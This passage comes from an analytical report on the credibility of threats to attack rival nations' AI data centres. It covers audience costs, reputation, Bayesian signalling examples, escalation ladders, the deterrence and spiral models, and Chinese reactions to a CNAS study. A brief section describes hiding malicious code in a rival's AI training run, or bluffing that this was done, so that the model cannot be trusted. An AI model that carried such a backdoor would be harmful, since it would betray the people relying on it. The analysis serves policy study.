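Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds the instalment costs and reducible costs mentioned earlier under assurances. In his experiments, all four types of signal could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. A threatener pays a reducible cost in advance but recovers some of it by carrying out the threat. For example, it could build shelters for its own data centres, which would be most useful if its attack provoked retaliation. But the shelters would be ambiguous evidence of resolve, because a state that only wanted to protect itself would build the same ones.

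### Whether leaders pay for backing down

Most research on tied hands concerns audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they make a foreign threat and then back down. The main evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers describe a crisis to members of the public, vary what the leader says and does, and ask whether people approve. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they grew as the crisis escalated.

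However, a leader may not be able to raise these costs at will. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that Tomz found higher costs when a country backed down after fighting had begun, but no evidence that displaying force beforehand raised them. This fits poorly with theories in which leaders show resolve by accepting ever larger audience costs during a crisis. If displays of force don't raise the costs, Washington would also find it harder to strengthen a threat against a Chinese data centre before attacking anything.

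Leaders can also reduce the political punishment for backing down. An experiment during the 2016 American presidential transition found that Republicans and Democrats would punish Donald Trump equally for an empty threat, but that he and Barack Obama could both soften the reaction by saying that backing down was in America's interest. A president who decided not to bomb a data centre could easily make that case. Some critics argue that punishment at home for inconsistency is a minor consideration, and that leaders avoid reckless bluffs mainly because empty threats are bad policy.

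*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, by Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, estimates each country's audience costs by fitting a model of repeated crises to the record of real disputes. A country with higher audience costs has more reason to start disputes, because opponents expect it to stand firm and tend to back down. Unlike surveys, this method uses what governments did, but the estimates depend on whether the model describes their choices correctly. If it does, leaders who face high audience costs may make more threats against AI programmes, and the targets should take those threats more seriously.

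The target also has to notice what a leader would lose by backing down. Most experiments on these audience costs survey citizens of the threatening country, but *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) looks at perceptions in the target country. Whether the target would notice is especially uncertain between the United States and China. American officials can watch Chinese state media condemn a foreign AI project, but they can't easily tell what Xi Jinping would lose by doing nothing about it.

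Audience costs may support threats better than they support promises. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint, reports a summer 2021 repeat of an earlier experiment. People still punished a leader who threatened force and then backed out. Unlike in the original experiment, they did not punish a leader who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. If that result holds, the public might punish an American president for failing to carry out a threat to attack Chinese data centres, but not for breaking a promise to leave them alone. Audience costs would then make the threat more believable, but not the assurance that has to accompany it.

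### Whether past behaviour builds credibility

Press (2004) concludes in *The Credibility of Power* that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the stakes and the forces on each side. He doubts that they judge it by what the threatener has done before. He studied German leaders' decisions in the crises of the 1930s, when Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Hitler. If past behaviour decided credibility, German leaders should have discounted British and French threats more with each concession. According to Press, they instead believed the threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it favoured Germany.

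The political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that Press looks for the effects of reputation at the wrong time. A rival's past behaviour affects what leaders believe about its interests, and by the time a crisis begins they may have forgotten where that belief came from. In 1982 Argentina's foreign minister expected Britain not to fight for the Falkland Islands because it had given way over Suez and Rhodesia. This reasoning helped persuade the junta to invade, but a historian who studied only the crisis after the invasion would find little sign of it.

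Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a data set of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001 to test whether states that back down face more challenges. A state counted as having backed down if it yielded in a dispute without using force. They assumed that the damage to its reputation was greatest in the following year and faded to nothing over a decade. They took account of military power, distance, alliances, democracy and how often each state got into disputes, and found the following:

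- A state that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not backed down for ten years.
- When they left out the opponent that had won the concession, the increase was about 60 per cent, so onlookers also seem to have drawn conclusions.
- A state that had not won a fight in the past ten years was 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.
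- A new leader did not wipe the slate clean.

This is good evidence that challenges follow concessions, but weaker evidence that reputation causes those challenges. A weakness that challengers noticed, but the measures of power didn't capture, may have led to both the concession and the next dispute. Serious disputes are also rare between most pairs of countries, so twice the usual chance can still be small.

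The two studies can be reconciled if a state's record affects whether a rival starts a challenge, while current forces and interests affect what happens once the crisis begins. In that case, a Chinese government considering whether to start an intelligence recursion next year might think about past American behaviour. If it had already started and received an ultimatum, it would probably care more about what American forces could do that week.

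Reputations from other disputes may not transfer easily to AI. States that had backed down over territory were more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the following year, but the effect of backing down over other issues was much smaller and not statistically significant. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, accepts that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denies that a state must intervene in one country to coerce another. American behaviour over Taiwan or tariffs may therefore reveal little about whether the United States would carry out a threat against data centres.

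*Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports growing agreement among researchers that both states and individual leaders have reputations, and argues that leaders can earn theirs through what they do at home. Soviet officials, for example, were reportedly impressed by Ronald Reagan's firmness in a domestic dispute. A president who forced American companies to stop a dangerous AI project might similarly persuade Beijing that he took the danger seriously, and might also reassure it.

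### Why secret cyber capabilities signal badly

A state can parade its missiles without making them less useful, but the best evidence that it can carry out a cyberattack can also let the target prevent it. Such attacks often depend on a flaw that the target doesn't know about. If Beijing showed Washington how it could enter an American company's training system, the company could fix the flaw. If Beijing only claimed to have a way in, Washington might not believe it.

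A state with many ways into a rival's systems could reveal one and keep the rest. This would be a costly signal, since it uses up something valuable, but a bluffer could reveal its only way in and hope the target assumed there were more. The demonstration might also lead the target to search all its systems and find some of the state's other ways in.

Even a successful demonstration is better evidence of capability than of resolve. A government willing to corrupt a few files in secret may not be willing to destroy a data centre. Cyberattacks usually cost less than air strikes and are easier to deny, so they are easier to use but show less resolve. Voters also can't punish a president for abandoning a secret threat, which removes one reason for the rival to believe it.

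A false claim of sabotage can sometimes do damage on its own. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. Washington might then hesitate to use the model for military work, because it's very hard to prove that a large AI system contains no hidden sabotage. Such a bluff works by making the target doubt its own system, even if the target expects no further attack.

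### How far a signal should change the target's mind

A signal is informative to the extent that resolved states send it more often than bluffers do. Suppose a target initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the threatener is resolved. Then the threatener makes a public statement that 80 per cent of resolved states and 60 per cent of bluffers would make. By Bayes' rule, the chance of resolve becomes

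(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.36.

Now suppose the threatener instead does something costly that 80 per cent of resolved states but only 10 per cent of bluffers would do. The chance becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77.

Resolved states are equally likely to send either signal, so the costly act is much more convincing only because bluffers rarely do it. If the target expected such an act and saw none, its estimate of the probability that the threatening state is resolved would fall to about 9 per cent.

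We can put these beliefs into the payoff model from earlier. Suppose a resolved threatener attacks at a rate of λ = 0.4, a chance of about 33 per cent each year, while a bluffer never attacks. With probability *p* of resolve, the target's expected payoffs are:

- Normal pace: *p*(140e^(−1.6) − 40) + (1 − *p*)100
- Fast programme: *p*(140e^(−0.8) − 55) + (1 − *p*)85

The fast programme is better only if *p* is above about 43 per cent.

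| What the target sees | Chance of resolve | Normal pace | Fast programme | Stopping | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal either way | 30% | 66 | 62 | −30 | Normal pace |
| A public statement | 36% | 59 | 57 | −30 | Normal pace |
| A costly act | 77% | 13 | 25 | −30 | Fast programme |

The statement leaves the target's pace unchanged, while the costly act convinces the target that the threatener is resolved and so makes it speed up. More evidence of resolve would not help, because even a target certain of an attack at this rate would value the fast programme at about 8, far more than stopping.

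Threatening a more powerful attack would deter the target only if it were almost sure the attack was coming. Even if a resolved threatener would attack immediately and always succeed, the target would stop only if it thought the threatener was more than about 93 per cent likely to be resolved. Below that, the chance of a bluff makes continuing worthwhile.

Signals of resolve are more useful if the threat is against speed alone. In the earlier example of such a threat, early success was worth 130 and the threatener attacked only fast programmes, at a rate of 0.4. The target keeps to its normal pace if it thinks the chance that the threatener is resolved is above about 16 per cent. At 30 per cent, it would therefore hold back before seeing any signal, and a signal of resolve would only strengthen its reasons for doing so.

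### When leaders would really attack

A target also needs some basis for its starting estimate, which was 30 per cent in the example. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the conditions that make preventive war over AGI more or less likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from the version that RAND published. A target could use them to ask the following about a threatener:

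- Does it expect AI to change the balance of power greatly, quickly and for a long time?
- Does it think an attack or some other preventive measure would work?
- How much does it expect to lose by attacking, including through retaliation?
- Does it believe that conflict is inevitable, or that a stronger rival would make unacceptable demands?

Preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first state will keep its lead. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that the danger depends heavily on whether national leaders believe in powerful AI. A leader who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy sees time to catch up and little reason to start a war.

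The same beliefs affect how urgently the target develops AI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win a major war easily. Policymakers who agree have limited reason for secrecy or haste. When both governments doubt that AI will be decisive, threats to attack are probably bluffs, and the target has little reason to hurry anyway. The situation is most dangerous when both governments expect a decisive advantage, because the threatener may attack and the target has the most to gain by finishing first.

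Burdette and Demelash judge the absolute probability of war to be low. They think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, says the same about preventive attacks. One possible reason is that a state with AGI may have better weapons and less fear of retaliation.

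This ranking is a problem for MAIM, which relies mainly on a lagging state threatening the leader. On Burdette and Demelash's analysis, a leader's threat against a rival that was catching up would be more believable. In the model by Roussel and colleagues described earlier, a lagging state was harder to persuade to pause. The most believable threats may therefore be aimed at the states with the most reason to speed up.

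They also suggest spreading AI work over many protected data centres, so that no single site is essential and attacks are less worthwhile. A threatener that would attack an exposed project might only be bluffing about a protected one, even though its fears had not changed.

### Delaney's estimates

Delaney's estimates for a Chinese threat against the United States, mentioned earlier, describe a sequence of three events:

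| Event | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Delaney multiplies the three estimates to get about 25 per cent, treating the premises as "largely independent", but also says that they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response. Delaney states the second and third estimates as conditional probabilities, which can be multiplied even if the events depend on one another. The result is too low only if Delaney made each estimate without fully allowing for the others.

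To see how much that could matter, suppose there are two equally likely types of American government. A cautious one backs down 90 per cent of the time, and China attacks it 80 per cent of the time. A stubborn one backs down 30 per cent of the time, and China attacks it 40 per cent of the time. Both averages are still 60 per cent, as in Delaney's estimates, but China is more likely to attack the type that is more likely to back down. This raises the chance of the whole sequence from 25 per cent to about 29.

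The 25 per cent figure covers only cases in which China does serious damage and the United States then gives in, so it is not the chance that a threat would work. It leaves out cases in which the United States slows down because of the threat alone. Delaney recognises that a government confident that it would be attacked and then give in might not race at all, or at least not visibly. The figure also leaves out cases in which an attack delays American AI and the United States then carries on. The first two estimates imply a 42 per cent chance of a Chinese attack that causes at least six months' delay, whatever happens next.

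Delaney reaches the 60 per cent chance of an attack by weighing China's strong motive against how hard its leaders may find it, psychologically and institutionally, to begin. Physical strikes on civilian AI projects would break with current norms, but they would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. An American official judging a Chinese threat should therefore give a lot of weight to what else is happening.

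### Calling a bluff by small steps

A target that suspects a bluff can test it in small steps. It might connect a few thousand more chips, then give its AI agents slightly more freedom, then let them run for longer without approval. If its rival doesn't retaliate, the target becomes more confident that the threat is empty. Delaney describes the United States doing this by gradually increasing its computing capacity and the size of its training runs.

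How much the target learns depends on the size of the steps. Suppose that, after the costly act in the example above, the target puts the chance that the threatener is resolved at 77 per cent. A resolved threatener responds to each step 30 per cent of the time, and a bluffer never does. After five steps without a response, the estimate falls to about 36 per cent, which is low enough that the target stops hurrying and returns to its normal pace. But it also continues the work that the threat was meant to stop.

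If the steps are so small that a resolved threatener would respond only 5 per cent of the time, the same five steps reduce the estimate only to 73 per cent. Such steps are safe because they rarely provoke a response, but for the same reason, silence is almost no evidence of a bluff. A target that forgets this may decide that the threatener is bluffing and then take a step that provokes an attack.

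The threatener can make testing harder by responding unpredictably. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what a jet or drone would have to do before NATO shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would never respond. Responding occasionally to small steps could keep a target similarly cautious. But the threatener would have to notice the step, which is much easier with an aircraft than with a change in how a company supervises its AI.

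### Early sabotage as a signal

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe responses. Delaney's ladder for China begins with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, moves to assassinations and missile strikes, and ends with nuclear weapons. A threatener can start at the bottom and climb if the target continues. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that climbing in this way would show the threatener's growing discomfort and willingness to go further. If talks have failed to make a red line clear, the target can at least learn from early sabotage that it has crossed one. Delaney adds that starting low would leave time to negotiate before an all-out war.

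Limited sabotage works best as a signal if the problem is a misunderstanding. A Chinese company might not know that Washington objects to AI agents choosing their own experiments. A brief, reversible disruption and a private explanation could make the objection clear with little harm to either side. The explanation is essential because the company could otherwise mistake the sabotage for an ordinary technical fault. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on the target knowing who attacked it. That may be true of sabotage meant only to stop a project, but the target can't learn how resolved a rival is from an attack if it doesn't know who carried it out.

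Early sabotage is less helpful if the target already understands the demand but doubts the threatener's resolve. States carry out cyberattacks against one another fairly often, so bluffers might too. If 90 per cent of resolved states and 70 per cent of bluffers would launch a small cyberattack, seeing one raises the estimated chance that the threatener would go on to bomb a data centre only from 30 to 36 per cent. That is no better than the public statement.

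A missile strike would be much more convincing, because few bluffers would risk it, but it could start the war that the ladder was supposed to avoid. Even smaller attacks carry some of this danger. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely connected to economic and military power, so an attack may look more aggressive than the attacker intended. If each of five steps had a 5 per cent chance of setting off a wider conflict, the chance across all five would be 23 per cent.

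Sabotage can also make it harder for the target to back down, since a Chinese leader who was willing to stop in private might feel unable to do so after a public attack. A secret attack would create less of this pressure, but would also be weaker evidence of resolve. For those who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests building data centres far from cities and military sites, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate. Early sabotage is therefore most useful for clarifying a demand, and a poor way to convince a sceptical target that something much worse will follow.

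### What a target can observe

| Evidence | Why it may indicate resolve | How a bluffer could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| A leader issues a public ultimatum | Backing down may lose the leader support at home | Word it vaguely, then say that restraint serves the national interest |
| A law requires a response if the target crosses the red line | Officials would have to break or change the law to do nothing | Include a waiver, or never officially find that the target crossed the line |
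| Missile or air forces move into range | Deployment uses up money and leaves other regions less protected | Send forces already due for an exercise and withdraw them later |
| The threatener prepares its economy for retaliation | Stockpiles and shelters are expensive and most useful in a conflict | Publicise preparations it needed anyway for storms, accidents or other enemies |
| It has carried out similar threats before | Its past actions suggest that it cares enough to accept the risks | Build a record against weak opponents, then threaten a strong one |
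| It reveals a way into the target's computers | It has given up something useful and may have others | Reveal its only way in and imply that there are more |
| It carries out limited sabotage | It has accepted some risk of retaliation | Choose an attack with little risk, or claim credit for an accident |
| It responds to small violations | It is watching closely and will not ignore everything | Respond only when doing so is cheap and safe |
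| Intercepted messages show leaders planning an attack | Private discussions may be more candid than public statements | Stage the discussions or leak a false plan |

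## Threats that harden a rival's resolve

A threat provokes a target when it changes what the target wants, or what it believes about the threatener, so that stopping looks worse or success looks better than it did. By contrast, a target that hurries to shorten its exposure to attack still wants the same things as before, and it would go back to its old pace if the threatener withdrew the threat.

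A bluff can therefore provoke a rival. Even leaders who consider a threat empty, and so have no strategic reason to respond, may be angered by it or conclude that they are dealing with an enemy. These reactions can also outlast the threat. If an American ultimatum convinced Beijing that Washington wanted to keep China weak, withdrawing the ultimatum would not necessarily change Beijing's mind.

A threat that hardens a rival's resolve speeds up its AI development only if the rival puts more chips, money or people into AI than it otherwise would, or saves time by cutting safety work. The rival may instead continue at the same pace, in which case the threat fails but the feared AI arrives no sooner, or it may respond by building missiles.

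### Deterrence and spirals

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis compared two accounts of how a rival responds to pressure. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so it takes a concession as a sign that the other side will give way again. In the spiral model, the rival mainly wants to be safe. It takes a threat as a sign of hostility and arms itself, which the first state then treats as proof that the threat was justified. Each government knows its own motives are defensive and assumes the other knows it too, so neither realises how frightening it looks.

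| | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
|---|---|---|
| What the target mainly wants | Gains at the threatener's expense | Security |
| What it infers from a threat | Expansion will meet resistance | The threatener is hostile |
| What it infers from a concession | The other side is weak | The other side may be safe to live with |
| Likely response to a firm threat | It holds back | It arms, hides its work or hurries |
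| The threatener's worst mistake | Giving way | Threatening |

A Chinese build-up after an American threat would fit either model. An ambitious China might have planned the build-up anyway, or thought the threat too weak to matter, while a frightened China might have started it in self-defence.

China's response to American restraint would be more informative. If American companies slowed their work in a way Beijing could check and China then raced to overtake them, the deterrence model would look more accurate. If China slowed down too, the spiral model would. Even this test could mislead, because a frightened government might keep going if it doubted the American slowdown would last, and an ambitious one might slow down for fear of losing control of its own AI. Timing would help separate the explanations. If Chinese spending rose after each new threat and eased when relations improved,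 fear would be a more likely cause than ambition.

Both models may apply to some extent. MIRI describes China as intent on using science and technology to match or exceed the United States, but thinks Washington also has reasons to be the aggressor and that neither country is likely to accept inferiority. A state can both fear its rival and want to overtake it. Whoever threatens such a state needs firmness to discourage the ambition and believable assurances to calm the fear.

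### How a threat can change a target's mind

Most simply, a threat can harden a rival's resolve by making its leaders angry. Leaders who feel insulted may accept losses that they would otherwise avoid. A threat can also provoke reactance, the psychologists' term for the urge to restore a freedom that someone is trying to take away. A government with little interest in fully autonomous AI research might want it more after a foreign power forbids it. Because the demand itself causes this reaction, reducing the threatened penalty might not help much.

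Leaders may also resist to protect their reputation. If Beijing gave in over AI, Washington or other governments might make new demands over trade or Taiwan. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that states face more challenges after backing down, so leaders have some reason to worry about this. The worry should be stronger when other governments are watching, so a private warning is less likely to provoke resistance than a public one.

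Domestic politics can add to the pressure. Companies and ministries that want more money for AI can cite a foreign threat, and opponents of caution can accuse its advocates of helping the enemy. Rivalry has some of this effect even without a threat of force. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed calls for his administration to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. MIRI says governments may let private companies press on because they fear any interference would spoil their chance of winning.

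Finally, a threat could change what the target believes about AI. A government would hardly risk war with a nuclear power over an ordinary commercial product. If Washington threatened to bomb a data centre, Chinese officials who had thought of AI as an industrial tool might conclude that it was far more important, or that American intelligence knew something they did not. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall warns that countries may be more tempted by pre-emptive war as they come to see AGI as a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. He calls talk of bombing data centres irresponsible and says it is taking hold in capitals around the world. A government that makes such a threat because it sees AGI as decisive could help persuade its rival of the same thing.

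This effect should be larger in a country whose leaders are not yet convinced that AGI is decisive. Beijing could learn more from an American threat than Washington would from a Chinese one, because many American officials and executives already talk about AI as a race with one winner.

In the earlier worked example, stopping was worth −30 to the target, which gave in only when the yearly chance of attack passed about 58 per cent. Suppose the target is China, and Beijing initially sees a one-in-three chance that Washington means to dominate it. Stopping is worth −50 if Washington does and −20 if it does not, for an expected value of −30. Washington then makes a threat that a domineering government would be twice as likely to make as a frightened one. Beijing's estimate rises to one in two, and the expected value of stopping falls to −35.

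Beijing now gives in only if the value of the fast programme from that example, 140e^(−2λ) − 55, falls below −35, which happens when the yearly chance of attack passes about 62 per cent. If Beijing also comes to believe, because of the threat, that success is worth 130 rather than 100, it gives in only above about 66 per cent, and it starts hurrying at a 5 per cent chance of attack instead of 6. If public humiliation then takes another 5 off the value of stopping, stopping is worth −40, the same as being attacked in the worked example. Carrying on at the normal pace is always worth slightly more than that, so no threat can make Beijing stop.

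The first two changes are fairly small, and a severe enough threat would still work. But provocation means a threat must be more severe before it restrains the rival, and the threatener may be unable or unwilling to go that far.

### Experiments on provocation and reactance

Historical cases are poor evidence of whether threats harden a rival's resolve, because states often threaten rivals that are already determined. A target's defiance may therefore reflect only the resolve it had before the threat. Survey experiments avoid this problem by describing an imaginary crisis to people and randomly varying whether it includes a threat or an attack.

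In "Coercion and Provocation" (2021), Allan Dafoe, Sophia Hatz and Baobao Zhang found evidence that coercion can increase a target's resolve, an effect they call provocation. The standard expectation is that threats and force weaken resolve by making defiance more harmful to the target. They designed their experiments to separate the effect of a coercive act from the effect of what it might reveal about the rival, since people who read about an attack may also assume that the attacker was more hostile all along. They explain the increase in resolve mainly by concern for reputation and honour.

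Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman tested reactance in "The Psychology of Coercion Failure" (2023) by comparing people's responses to a coercive threat and to similar situations without coercion. People resisted more in response to the threat. If a target resists partly because someone is giving it orders, making the threat more credible may not remove that resistance.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the target resists to protect its reputation, the threatener could deliver the demand in secret or let the target present its compliance as a free decision. Secrecy would do less to prevent reactance, because the target's leaders would still know they were being ordered about. Limits on both sides might ease both problems, since leaders could describe them as an agreement rather than a surrender.

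Neither set of experiments was about AI. They measured whether people became more willing to stand firm, not whether they wanted a government to develop a technology faster. Someone could say that China should ignore an American ultimatum without wanting it to build data centres more quickly.

Ordinary people are also imperfect stand-ins for leaders. A president has intelligence reports, advisers and more experience of threats, and would have to live with the consequences of a war. However, in a 2022 review of experiments that gave the same treatments to elites and the public, Joshua Kertzer found that the two groups differ less than political scientists tend to assume. Public anger can also influence leaders who do not share it. It is hard to judge how strongly it would influence China's leaders, because they do not face competitive elections and have considerable control over what the public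 hears about a foreign threat.

### War games

Players in a war game act as governments, so the game can follow a crisis over several moves. In the exercises mentioned earlier, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, MIRI's author saw sabotage slow both sides without halting either.

Both sides slowed down in these games because of the sabotage. The slowdown sometimes comforts people who worry about acceleration, but the players may still have become more determined after each attack. To measure provocation, the organisers would have to run the same game many times, with and without the threat, and compare how much the players chose to invest.

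A few games also provide little evidence about rare outcomes. If sabotage failed to halt development in ten independent games, the true chance of a halt in each game could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Repeated games with the same designers are not independent, because the designers' rules determine how much damage a cyberattack does and how quickly a laboratory recovers.

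*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which use a different format. Participants receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis for American security or the American economy and a sign of where AI is heading. They discuss it with someone playing the National Security Advisor. The exercises are meant to help the United States prepare, so they are better suited to studying American decisions than Chinese ones. Participants can guess how Beijing would take a threat, but their guesses will reflect whichever of Jervis's models they already believe.

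### What CNAS published and what the headlines made of it

*Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS study by Jacob Stokes, unintentionally tested how Chinese commentators respond to talk of attack. Its executive summary is fairly restrained. Stokes writes that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes prove unworkable. He recommends diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI.

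Other recommendations are more confrontational. CNAS wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. It also wants officials to simulate a crisis to work out when and how Washington could intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. The summary does not mention bombing, although an intervention could include it.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing in the full study that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". TechRadar quotes his warning, also from the study, that bombing "would cross a major threshold". In these passages, Stokes treats a strike as technically possible and as the most dangerous option.

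Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), on the Chinese-language site Huaqiao Wang (华侨网), reports that he wanted the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The options reportedly included preventive strikes before China had AGI. This goes beyond an academic list of possibilities, but it is advice to prepare for a decision about bombing rather than advice to bomb.

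Headlines blurred the difference. Wilkins's headline in Futurism reported that Stokes said it was time to "consider" strikes, which is close to what he said. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), presented the idea as a proposal. The entry's AI-written summary calls it a recommendation, though the OECD says the monitor does not represent its official views. TechRadar's headline began "Bomb Chinese data centers", which reads as an order.

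The articles also changed smaller details. According to Wilkins, Stokes wrote that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems. TechRadar quotes the same phrase about sabotage but says the United States "should" do it. Both articles also say Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but he assumes its arrival only for the sake of the analysis and declines to predict it.

CNAS itself promoted the study very differently. Its newsletter *Sharper* (2026), published on 2 September, describes the study as an account of the choices and risks facing both countries and doesn't mention strikes. A Chinese official would have found little in the newsletter to be angry about, but might have thought Washington was close to war after reading only the TechRadar headline. Anyone who wants to send a precise warning has to allow for the possibility that the target will hear a cruder version first.

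### How Chinese commentators answered

The Global Times commentary that compared talk of strikes to terrorism also argued that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had moved from "a contest over rules into fantasies of force". The writer treated one study as evidence about American intentions in general, as the spiral model predicts. But the commentary called for open international cooperation on AI, not for China to develop AI faster.

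Huaqiao Wang's article also had an angry tone, but it pointed out that a think tank's report is not a decision of the American government. It also quoted an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who called such strikes extremely reckless. Readers therefore learned that Americans disagreed about the strikes, which should make the report weaker evidence of official hostility.

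The headline of *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), from the Shanghai video outlet Kankan News (看看新闻), attributes to an AI expert the view that Americans talk about attacking Chinese data centres because the United States is getting anxious. If the country making a threat seems worried about losing, the target may decide that its own programme is doing well and deserves more support.

Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times, gave the most belligerent answer in a social media post on 4 September. According to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (*胡錫進：美國若敢做這件事 中國應打擊美國本土目標*), he said that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate, first against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and then against targets in the United States itself. He also wanted China to pass 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, ahead of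 the Pentagon's forecast that it would do so by 2030.

Hu's reasoning follows the deterrence model. He thinks Washington may attack if it expects China not to hit back, and that the firmer and better prepared China is, the more likely it is to avoid a showdown. An American official who reasoned the same way would respond to a faster Chinese nuclear build-up with more firmness. Two governments can therefore create a spiral even if both follow the deterrence model in good faith.

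His post is still weak evidence of provocation. Hu is a commentator and no longer edits the newspaper, and he had called for more warheads many times before CNAS published anything. He also asked for faster nuclear expansion, not faster AI development.

Evidence that threats sped up China's AI development would have to show China doing more than it had already planned. An angry editorial doesn't show that, since it takes almost no effort to publish and may be aimed at readers at home or at American politicians. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists some of China's plans as they stood fourteen months before the CNAS study. Beijing wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, had an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, and was linking public and private data centres into a national computing network. If that network grows in 2027, the growth may have nothing to do with Stokes.

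### What Chinese officials said

In their statements over the following days, the Chinese ministries were responding to other American documents. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. The next day the Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique. According to the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry also threatened firm countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, but was open to talks between the governments.

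The Foreign Ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she had not read the reports. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, she credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness and said the two countries should cooperate more.

The Chinese response to Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September is more revealing, because Amodei was calling for a global slowdown, which he said would require Chinese cooperation. He also warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead and wanted to keep restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. According to WYSO, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

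This reaction fits the spiral model, in which a target that already expects hostility looks for it even in an offer to slow down. But the essay did contain measures directed at China, so Beijing could object without misreading it. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the broadcaster that, from Beijing's perspective, it was unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing power. An ambitious government would have made the same complaint to get the restrictions lifted, so the statements cannot show which model applies.

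### Whether Beijing expects a decisive moment

Chinese official policy has so far concentrated on using AI throughout the economy. RAND describes the discussion in Beijing as less abstract and more focused on industrial applications than Washington's talk of a race to AGI. By 2030, the government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value to other industries, including manufacturing, farming and health care. It also wants military benefits. China can reach these goals gradually, and would not lose them all if another country built AGI a few months earlier.

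Writing for CNAS a year later, Stokes sees a less settled picture. Stokes examines China's approach through four interpretations and concludes that it is a messy mixture of them all. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

Chinese leaders worry about foreign advantages in AI. WYSO reports that on 13 September a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their lead to hinder innovation elsewhere. The leaders' fear is of lasting pressure and dependence, and a government can have that fear without believing that the first state to build AGI will dominate everyone else.

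RAND and CNAS are American observers working largely from outside, and a secret Chinese programme might not appear in public plans. But if their account is right, an American threat of attack could change Beijing's view of AI more than a Chinese threat could change Washington's. Signs of a change would include deadlines for AGI in official plans, a central body with authority over the leading laboratories, or an order moving scarce chips from commercial services to frontier research. Any of these would be much better evidence than an editorial that the threat had provoked Beijing, especially if Chinese officials had rejected the same step beforehand.

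## What nuclear programmes did under threat

States have been threatening, sabotaging and bombing one another's nuclear programmes since the Second World War. These cases are the closest precedent for threats against AI, but they are hard to interpret. A bombing destroys equipment and removes any doubt about whether the attacker was bluffing, so a government's reaction to one may be a poor guide to how it would react to a warning. Bombed governments also tend to hide their work, and outsiders who later discover a large secret programme can wrongly conclude that the work sped up when it was only hidden.

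### Iraq before the bombing

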